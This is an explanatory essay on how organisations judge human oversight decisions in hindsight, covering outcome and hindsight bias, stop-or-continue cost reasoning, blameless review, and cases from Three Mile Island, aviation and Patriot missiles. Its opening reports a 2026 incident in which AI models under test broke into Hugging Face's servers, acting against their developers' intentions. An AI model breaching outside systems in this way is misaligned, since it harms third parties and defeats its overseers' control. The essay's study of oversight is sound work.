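# Human Oversight Decisions Later Judged Mistaken: What Incident Reports and Reviews Show

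## What overseers decide, and when a regretted decision was a mistake

Human oversight means that a person is assigned to watch an automated system and has some power to check, stop or correct it. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, investigated a security alert about a test of its AI models and advised that the test did not need to stop. The following month, models being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

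The on-call staff were overseers, a word that also covers plant operators, reviewers and managers. Their advice was an oversight decision, meaning a choice to approve, reject, stop, continue, restart, escalate, launch or do nothing. It is now a regretted decision because the organisation thinks the staff could have decided differently. That regret is easy to document, but it is much harder to settle whether the decision was a mistake when the staff made it.

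### The kinds of decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means checking a system against some benchmark, and intervening ranges from correcting one output to halting or redesigning the whole system. Between the two, the overseer assesses the risk and decides what to do. The paper lists doing nothing as one of the options.

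Approval is the most familiar decision. A system proposes a command or a debt notice, and a person allows or blocks it. An overseer dismisses an alert after concluding that something a monitoring tool flagged does not warrant action. The June advice at OpenAI was close to a dismissal, though the staff did investigate first. When deciding whether to restart after a halt, the overseer has to judge whether the cause of the halt is gone. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after taking a compromised internal service offline.

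The decision not to intervene is the hardest to find afterwards, because nobody records that they watched the system and left it alone.

A single decision to launch a system can affect thousands of cases. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise exam grades from schools' past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

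Finally, some people set the conditions under which others oversee. They decide how many cases a reviewer must clear, who receives which alerts, and who may stop the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to override the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers under those managers who left a wrong category in place still made a decision, but their managers had largely determined it. Gaube and colleagues place setting such conditions and reviewing individual cases in separate layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI tool's report on one patient, while a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

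### Approving each action, or watching with a power to stop

Lawyers and engineers often call oversight "human in the loop" when a person must approve every output, and "human on the loop" when a person monitors the system and can intervene. The distinction appears in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. If the person does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, while one that is only monitored carries on.

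Approval therefore looks safer, but it requires the overseer's attention at every step, and people scrutinize requests less carefully as they face one after another. This decline is called approval fatigue. Monitoring spares the overseer most of those requests, but a harmful action may be over before anyone notices it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, move from approving each action to approving actions automatically. (An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal.) By default, users must approve each action. Those with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns,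 compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking everything to stepping in when something goes wrong, and that may well be right. The most common reasons for interrupting, however, were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%), neither of which is quite what people mean by a safety stop. An interruption rate also doesn't give the most useful figure, the catch rate, which is the share of a system's harmful errors that overseers stop. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, the share of agents' actions with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

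### A bad outcome and a bad decision

The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet," and said it should be evaluated on the stakes and the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes him and describes this point as elementary to decision analysts. People outside that profession often show outcome bias, which is judging the same decision as worse because it turned out badly.

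Suppose an overseer gets an alert about a running system. If the harm happens, it will cost $50 million. Stopping the system costs $200,000 in lost work. Stopping is right when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of harm if the system keeps running, L is the cost of that harm and C is the cost of stopping. The break-even chance is C divided by L, here 0.4%.

With a 2% chance of harm, the expected loss from carrying on is $1 million, five times the cost of stopping, so the overseer should stop. With a 0.2% chance, it is $100,000, half the cost of stopping, so the overseer should carry on. If two overseers each face one of these alerts, both carry on, and the harm occurs both times, the damage is identical. Everyone involved will regret both decisions, but only the overseer who faced the 2% chance made a mistake.

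Suppose overseers let through 1,000 alerts, half with a 2% chance of harm and half with a 0.2% chance. On average, 11 end in harm. Ten of those are 2% alerts, which were mistakes to let through, and one is a 0.2% alert, which was a sound decision. The other 490 mistakes turn out fine, and no one investigates them. Baron and Hershey note that a bad outcome is fair initial evidence of a bad decision if the outcome is all we know, but that "we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry" into decisions that turn out well.

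The proportions also depend on how good the overseers are. If they stop 490 of the 500 dangerous alerts, the ten they miss produce 0.2 harms on average, while the 500 they rightly let run still produce one. Five out of six regretted decisions are then sound. A competent team's regrets can therefore be mostly bad luck, so counting regrets is a poor way to compare teams.

American lawyers call this arithmetic the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case about barges breaking loose, he made liability depend on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the injury multiplied by its probability. Hand himself cautioned that such formulas help people focus on the relevant factors, according to *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*. His caution is fair because a stop may, for instance, come too late to prevent the whole harm. If stopping only halves the chance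 of harm, the break-even point in the example doubles to 0.8%.

A deeper objection is that the person who benefits from not stopping is often not the person who suffers the harm. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) contrasts the economic view of negligence with a Kantian one. On the strictest Kantian view, exposing others to a significant risk without their consent is unreasonable, however burdensome the precaution. Many people seem to partly share this view. In five experiments, Jaeger gave 1,046 participants simple negligence cases that stated the burden, probability and harm. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution's burden was smaller than the expected harm. But a higher probability of harm also made them harsher than the formula implies, even when Jaeger told them what cost-benefit analysis recommended. The participants were lay people reading short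 vignettes, so professional investigators may judge differently. Still, a reviewer and an overseer could agree on the burden, probability and harm and disagree about the decision.

### When the estimate is the mistake

Real alerts do not come with a probability, so the overseer has to estimate one. An overseer who estimates 0.2% and carries on has reasoned correctly from that estimate. But if the available evidence pointed to 2%, the estimate was a mistake, and the decision was mistaken even though it followed correctly from the estimate.

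Automation bias, which is relying on a system's output over contrary evidence or failing to look for such evidence, can lead an overseer to a low estimate of the chance of harm. So can a history of harmless alerts. Suppose an overseer has seen 20 similar alerts come to nothing. If each had a 0.2% chance of harm, there was a 96% chance that all 20 would be harmless. If each had a 2% chance, there was still a 67% chance. Past outcomes are legitimate evidence about the odds, but 20 of them barely help distinguish an alert that warrants a stop from one that does not.

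The overseer can also err by deciding too early, because skipping a cheap inquiry can be a mistake even if the overseer's guess is reasonable. If the alert is equally likely to be the 2% kind or the 0.2% kind, the average chance of harm is 1.1%, so stopping at once is right, at a cost of $200,000. But if an hour's inquiry would reveal which kind it is, the overseer would stop only half the time and otherwise carry on at an expected loss of $100,000. That lowers the average cost to $150,000, so the inquiry is worth up to $50,000, provided the harm cannot happen within the hour.

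Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it: the decision maker alone, the later judge alone, or both. Information that became available only after a decision has no bearing on the decision's quality, so it should not count against the overseer. In an organisation, though, a colleague may have known something that the overseer did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour a month before the June alert. If the on-call staff never learned of this, a low estimate could have been reasonable for them and still a failure of the company. If they did, their decision should be judged by how they interpreted it.

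Reviewers can get the estimate wrong too. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, can lead them to estimate 2% when the overseer's evidence supported only 0.2%.

### Incident reports and post-incident reviews

An incident report records that an event happened. An organisation publishes it or files it with a regulator or a database, and it can be as short as a date, a system and a description of the harm. A post-incident review examines how and why the incident happened and what should change. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026 was an incident report. Its long technical account of 26 August was a review, though OpenAI wrote that the document focused on technical lessons and that it was separately still reviewing its processes for responding to alignment incidents, in which models act against their developers' intentions.

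A report can establish that a decision was regretted, but it is seldom enough to establish that the decision was a mistake. For that, someone has to reconstruct what the overseer saw at the time, how likely the harm looked, what would have been lost by stopping, and what else the overseer could have done. Only the overseer can supply some of this. As Baron and Hershey observe, judging by outcomes makes most sense when the decision maker knew a lot that the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. The threat of punishment creates that motive. This is a practical argument for blameless reviews, in which reviewers ask what made a decision seem reasonable and do not punish the person who made it.

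Some organisations also write up near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In the example of the 1,000 alerts, only these write-ups could reveal any of the 490 mistakes that turned out fine.

### What an overseer needs

A review may find that the overseer never had a real chance of deciding well. Recent frameworks largely agree on what that requires. The EDPS names four conditions: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Langer and colleagues give a similar list that also includes self-control. They note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

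The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the sources overlap. EDPS took its four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, and Langer helped write both that paper and the framework by Gaube and colleagues. This group also hasn't measured whether meeting the conditions reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four fields, from hiring to insulin delivery, and found it useful for exposing gaps, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave the job to the other. Better evidence for the list comes from what happened when a condition was missing.

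The information an overseer needs has to exist, and the overseer then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate requirements. Overseers also need time, competence and authority. EDPS describes social media moderators who must assess flagged content within seconds, and cites judges and police officers in the Basque Country who often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the grading algorithm.

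Motivation is the condition for effective oversight that organisations most easily undermine. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

Gaube and colleagues also count the effort, money and reputational damage involved in intervening. Together these are C in the worked example, and the organisation largely controls them. If a stop cost $2 million instead of $200,000, the break-even chance of harm would rise from 0.4% to 4%, and an overseer facing a 2% chance would be right to carry on. Many more stops are worthwhile when staff can pause and resume a test cheaply. An overseer who expects personal blame for a needless stop, but little for a harm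 that everyone else missed too, will let a system run longer than the organisation would have wanted.

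## Three Mile Island and the experiments on hindsight, 1975 to 1991

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water through a stuck valve. The water fell below the top of the core, and much of the fuel overheated. If the operators had left the cooling pumps alone, the incident would have been minor. Some investigators named operator error as the cause. Others agreed that the operators had erred but wanted to know why, and accident reviewers still disagree in the same way.

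### What the operators saw

The damaged unit was a pressurised water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser maintains that pressure. It holds water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high. That morning the valve opened as it should but then failed to close, and water escaped through it for more than two hours.

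The control room had an indicator light for the valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut.

The emergency pumps started automatically and delivered 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators reduced the flow to less than 100 because of the reading on the pressuriser's water-level gauge. No gauge measured the water level in the core, so they used the pressuriser level to judge how much water the reactor held. This usually works, but it fails when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure drops, water elsewhere in the system boils and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rises while the reactor empties.

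Training had taught the operators to keep the water in the pressuriser at a specified level. They worried about the plant "going solid", which means that water fills the pressuriser and leaves no steam to absorb changes in pressure. The gauge showed the level rising, and to operators who believed the valve was shut, pumping in another 1,000 gallons a minute looked like the dangerous option.

The operators had evidence against that belief. The pressure was falling, and the pressure and temperature readings on the panel together implied that the cooling water was turning to steam, but no instrument combined the two. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the block valve, a second valve that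 could shut off the leak. Trusting the light over the falling pressure fits the definition of automation bias, but the designers had also installed a light that could not reveal this fault.

### What lay behind the operators' error

About four months after the accident, staff of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a report, which Time magazine covered under the headline *Human error is to blame*. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, was meanwhile showing visitors a film that attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. Time called this explanation glib.

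The President's Commission reached a conclusion closer to the film's than to the headline's. It is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Commission found that the operators had made improper decisions, and that the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open if they had not throttled the pumps. But it rejected the view that operator error was the fundamental cause. It wrote that the operators' training may have been adequate for normal running but left even senior staff unprepared for a confusing accident. A reader could take the procedures as an instruction to do the wrong thing. Unlike the company's film, the Commission held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these shortcomings.

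Most other investigators reached the same conclusion. *Three Mile Island* (1980), by the congressional audit office GAO, compared eight investigations and found that most attributed the accident to a combination of problems with equipment, training, design and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

The choice between the two explanations affects what a plant changes after an accident. If managers blame the operators, they can retrain or replace them, but the new crew will still rely on the same indicator light.

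### The warning from Davis-Besse

A different crew had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they trusted the level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences. Reviewers would call it both a near miss and a precursor, meaning an earlier, smaller event with the same causes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later titled his account of the two events *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

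Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo urging the company to send plants clear instructions. He proposed that operators be allowed to stop high-pressure injection only if the low-pressure pumps had taken over and run steadily for ten minutes, or if the reactor was back at normal pressure and no hotter than normal. Neither condition was met when the operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow, so the rule would have required them to leave the pumps on.

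No new instructions went out. An NRC official pointed out the likelihood of this operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed the misleading pressuriser level more than a year before the accident. Nobody passed either warning on to the plants. After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator at Three Mile Island complained to superiors about the control room, and the utility did nothing. The Kemeny Commission described the general failing as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues, but nobody resolved them or told those who most needed to know.

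Trained crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island read a rising gauge in the same way, which suggests that the error came from something the crews had in common. But the Davis-Besse crew found the leak in 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew needed more than two hours. The difference could reflect skill, luck or the much gentler conditions at Davis-Besse, which was at 9% power, and the comparison alone does not show which.

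The warnings are stronger evidence against the organisations than anything investigators concluded afterwards, because they predate the accident. WASH-1400, a federal study of 1974, had also estimated that small leaks like this one were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated. According to the Commission, the study's figures implied that such an accident should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. Even so, an investigator who searches the files after an accident will find the memos whose warnings came true. The Commission's findings do not show how many equally urgent memos at Babcock & Wilcox concerned things that never happened, and that number affects how blameworthy it was to miss this one.

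### Bainbridge's ironies

The Commission criticised the preparation of operators at one plant. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation itself tends to leave people badly prepared.

She wrote that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. But designers make errors too, and the operator has to cope with them. Designers also automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

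People are poorly placed to do either. Skills fade without practice, and someone who only watches a process gets little practice at running it. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

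When designers use a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person and do so faster, the overseer cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

Her paper is a short argument based on research on industrial control, and it does not measure how large these effects are. Three Mile Island also supports the opposing argument, that designers should prevent operators from overriding automatic systems, because the automatic system there acted correctly and operators overrode it. But locking operators out is safe only for accidents that designers have foreseen, and the same designers and regulators had neglected the kind of slow leak that occurred. They had concentrated on large breaks,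 which leave operators little time to act.

### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

The Kemeny Commission concluded that, given all the deficiencies it had found, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". The 1974 estimate supported this conclusion, but the Commission was writing after the accident, which left it open to hindsight bias.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) called this bias creeping determinism, and its experiments are the usual starting point for research on it. Fischhoff gave students 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how likely each had been. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred, which was false for three of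 them.

Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. When the text reported a Gurkha victory instead, the estimated chance of that outcome rose from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students gave the outcome they had been told a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. The remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more relevant to students who thought the British had won.

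Some of that increase could be reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledged, because learning how one war ended tells you something about wars of that kind. That explanation fits his next two experiments less well. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. A reviewer who judges how likely the harm looked to an overseer is doing much the same task.

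On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, and the effect was larger for less likely outcomes. In the earlier example of alerts, a reviewer who doubles the odds would see a 0.2% alert as a 0.4% alert, which is at the break-even point. With the largest ratio Fischhoff found, 3.5, the reviewer would see it as a 0.7% alert, and a sound decision would look like a mistake. The least likely outcome in his experiments had a chance of about 6%, so applying these ratios to rarer events is a guess.

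Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study, from 2021, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a medium-sized effect with 890 participants. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and one team concluded that the original has low replicability. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular review is uncertain.

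Outcome bias is a separate problem, since it can distort a verdict even when the reviewer gets the probabilities right. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

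This first experiment had only 20 participants, all students, and each rated both versions of a case at different points in a list of 15. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the unsuccessful version higher in 9%, even though many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

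A later experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, so the decision maker could not have known anything the judge did not. Participants still showed the bias, and even marked down a man who took a safe $200 if they learned that the gamble he had refused would have paid $300. Overseers who stop a system mostly don't face that comparison, because usually nobody finds out what the system would have done.

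*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one outcome, as a real reviewer would. Decisions that ended well averaged 1.78 and those that ended badly 0.68, a wider gap than in 1988. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought they should consider the outcome. Only 44 said they should not, and even they rated the successes higher. A review board that ignores outcomes on principle may therefore find it hard to explain its verdicts to the public.

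### When the judges are experts

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the outcome of a case affects how professionals judge care in their own field. They took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers were 112 practising anaesthetists who did not know the purpose of the study. Each saw only one version of a case and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

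The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 when they did the reverse. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. The reviewers worked from summaries, so some may have suspected that a permanent injury resulted from a lapse the summary left out. That would be a sensible inference, but two anaesthetists who had given the same care would still receive different verdicts.

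When reviewers all know the outcome, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right, so using several reviewers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarises a meeting at which Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers, described a related study. Pairs of experts independently judged the same malpractice files. They agreed fairly well about permanent injuries but only slightly about temporary ones. Cheney thought they agreed more about permanent injuries because reviewers tend to condemn the care in those cases.

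Reviewers seem to be influenced by the outcome even when they concentrate on the reasoning. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners assessed diagnostic decisions. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. Most of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's process, but the average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 was a fail.

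### Rebuilding the decision before judging it

Fischhoff's experiments show that telling reviewers to disregard the outcome has little effect. Accident researchers have instead developed a procedure for reviewers to work through before they reach a verdict. Sidney Dekker, whose *Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* is a standard text on it, assumes that what people did made sense to them at the time, so the reviewer's job is to find out why. Versions of the procedure differ, but the steps are roughly these.

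1. Fix the moment of the decision and collect records that people made before the outcome was known. Interviews are needed too, but they come with a problem. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, the participants remembered having given higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. An overseer may sincerely recall a suspicion that was never there.
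2. Rebuild what the person could see, including everything that competed for attention. At Three Mile Island this means the light, the gauge and the 100 alarms together. It excludes much of what the investigators later knew. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. The investigators also had data from a recorder that the manufacturer had installed temporarily during start-up and never removed.
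3. Establish what the person knew and believed. The operators believed that the valve was shut and that the pressuriser level reflected the water in the reactor.
4. Ask what the person was trying to do. The operators were trying to keep the pressuriser from filling, a legitimate aim that conflicted with keeping the core covered.
5. Work out what the person had the power to do, and at what cost. The operators could have restored the flow or closed the block valve at any time. Unlike the Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides, they had enough authority. They lacked a correct picture of the plant.
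6. Only now judge the decision, by asking whether a competent person with that information, training and authority would probably have chosen differently.

Applying these steps to Three Mile Island shows that most sources of the operators' wrong estimate were outside the control room. Their decision was still not a good one, because they had the pressure readings in front of them and discounted them. Later systems analyses of accidents extended the search for sources of error further up the organisation.

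When reviewers who know the outcome skip the steps, they predictably simplify the situation that people faced, according to David Woods and colleagues, quoted in a commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper. The reviewers lose sight of the uncertainties and competing demands until the correct choice seems "crystal clear".

The bias is better established than the method's ability to correct it. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions reduced their outcome bias, which is roughly what the fourth step does. The result is encouraging, but the study did not test whole reviews. The advice has still spread, including to probation offices. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) tells staff who review cases to consider what was known when the decision was made.

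### Does this excuse negligence?

A patient reviewer can find a reason for almost any decision. The objection is that if every mistake made sense to the person who made it, nobody is ever at fault, and people who expect no consequences will take less care. Baron and Hershey themselves give two reasons for letting outcomes influence punishment. They note that the severity of the harm is some clue to how negligent someone was, and that a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others.

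The usual reply is "just culture". The psychologist James Reason set it out in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), where he rejected both punishing every error and forgiving every act. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed a widely used version that sorts conduct by the person's attitude to the risk. Someone who reads the wrong gauge has made an error, and the organisation should support that person and fix the display. Someone who has drifted into a shortcut without recognising the danger needs coaching. Discipline is for recklessness, which means taking a risk known to be substantial and unjustified. The outcome does not affect the classification, so a reckless act that harmed nobody still deserves discipline.

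Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which reviewers ask whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation. Reviewers usually have to imagine the answer, but for Three Mile Island they had the example of the crew at Davis-Besse, who had also trusted the pressuriser level.

One problem with the test is that everyone passes where bad practice is normal. Most of the Australian staff who sent out Robodebt notices without proper checks would have passed, because their colleagues were doing the same under the same targets. Supporters of just culture would answer that this result is useful because it directs attention to whoever set the targets. That answer is persuasive only if someone then examines the managers' decisions as closely as the staff's, and a company that reviews itself has little incentive to do so.

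The line between error and recklessness is also subject to the biases it is meant to guard against. To call someone reckless, a reviewer must decide how obvious the risk was to them, and hindsight distorts that judgement. Dekker has therefore argued that who draws the line matters more than where an organisation draws it. An organisation can at least write down its categories before an incident and have someone with no stake in finding a culprit apply them. Neither precaution removes the bias, but judging by results produces the larger distortions that Caplan and colleagues measured.

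So blameless review is compatible with the belief that people are sometimes to blame. Organisations that use it give up most punishment for honest errors in exchange for candour, and aviation is the longest-running example.

### Getting people to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but as with Davis-Besse, the people who needed the lesson worked for another company, and United had no channel for warning them.

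The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report such events, but few pilots trusted an agency that could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no regulatory power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a description of what went wrong, on a form with a detachable strip for the sender's name and contact details. Analysts read the report and may telephone the sender to clarify it. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it as proof that the sender reported, and remove identifying details from the account before it enters the database. NASA sends alerts that omit names to the FAA and others who can act on the hazards.

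People have two incentives to report. Their reports are confidential, and the FAA agrees not to fine them or suspend their licences for a violation they have reported, although it may still record the violation. The conditions resemble just culture written as a regulation. The violation must have been inadvertent, the person must have reported it within ten days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

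Hospitals copied the approach. At the meeting where Cheney spoke, William Runciman described an Australian scheme for reporting anaesthesia incidents that by then covered 80 hospitals. In 40% of the reported incidents, the patient suffered no ill effect. According to Cooper, Runciman argued that such reports were a better basis for understanding accidents than the accidents themselves, because people withhold so much once serious harm has occurred.

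Reports of this kind cannot show how common a mistake is, because people choose what to report. A pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file a report than one whose error broke no rule. NASA therefore warns users not to infer how often a problem occurs from the number of reports. The experiments also suggest that outcome bias will lead reviewers of near misses to judge decisions too kindly rather than too harshly, because they know that things turned out well. Two organisations investigated the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which ended without serious consequences, and neither sent the plants any new instructions.

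## Patriot missiles and Uber's test car, 2003 to 2019

The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to find the stuck valve, but a US Army Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen was an enemy weapon. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board. In March 2018, the driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a few seconds to avoid a woman crossing the road but spent most of that time looking down towards her phone.

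With so little time, an overseer depends heavily on decisions others made months earlier about training, alarms and staffing. Investigators of both cases traced those decisions, but they still had to judge how much the person at the controls was at fault.

### The minute before the Tornado

The Army crew was operating Patriot, an air defence system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. As John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on the system for more than 35 years.

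The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

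The crew could not see why the display was wrong. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The jet's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where.

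The Royal Air Force board of inquiry listed all of these as contributory factors, along with the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats, and their training did not focus on the weapons Iraq had or on recognising false alarms. The board thought if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

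*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence. That verdict seems fair. Waiting is often the easiest way to learn more about an alarm, but this crew had reason to think that waiting could kill them. Their estimate of the danger was badly wrong, but most of the error came from the software, the missing codes and training that had taught them not to question the display.

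### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot engaged anything. They had the batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

Later in the invasion, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators eventually attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who commanded several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired a missile. The missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

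With the new precaution in place, a preparatory order had the same effect as a decision to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and it recommended an official reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. The board did ask what the evidence showed at the time, but an answer has to allow for how much of it the director could have taken in during the missile's flight, when he may not have realised he had ordered a launch. Hawley's stronger point is that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who also believed the system was reliable.

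### Trust, training and the demand for vigilance

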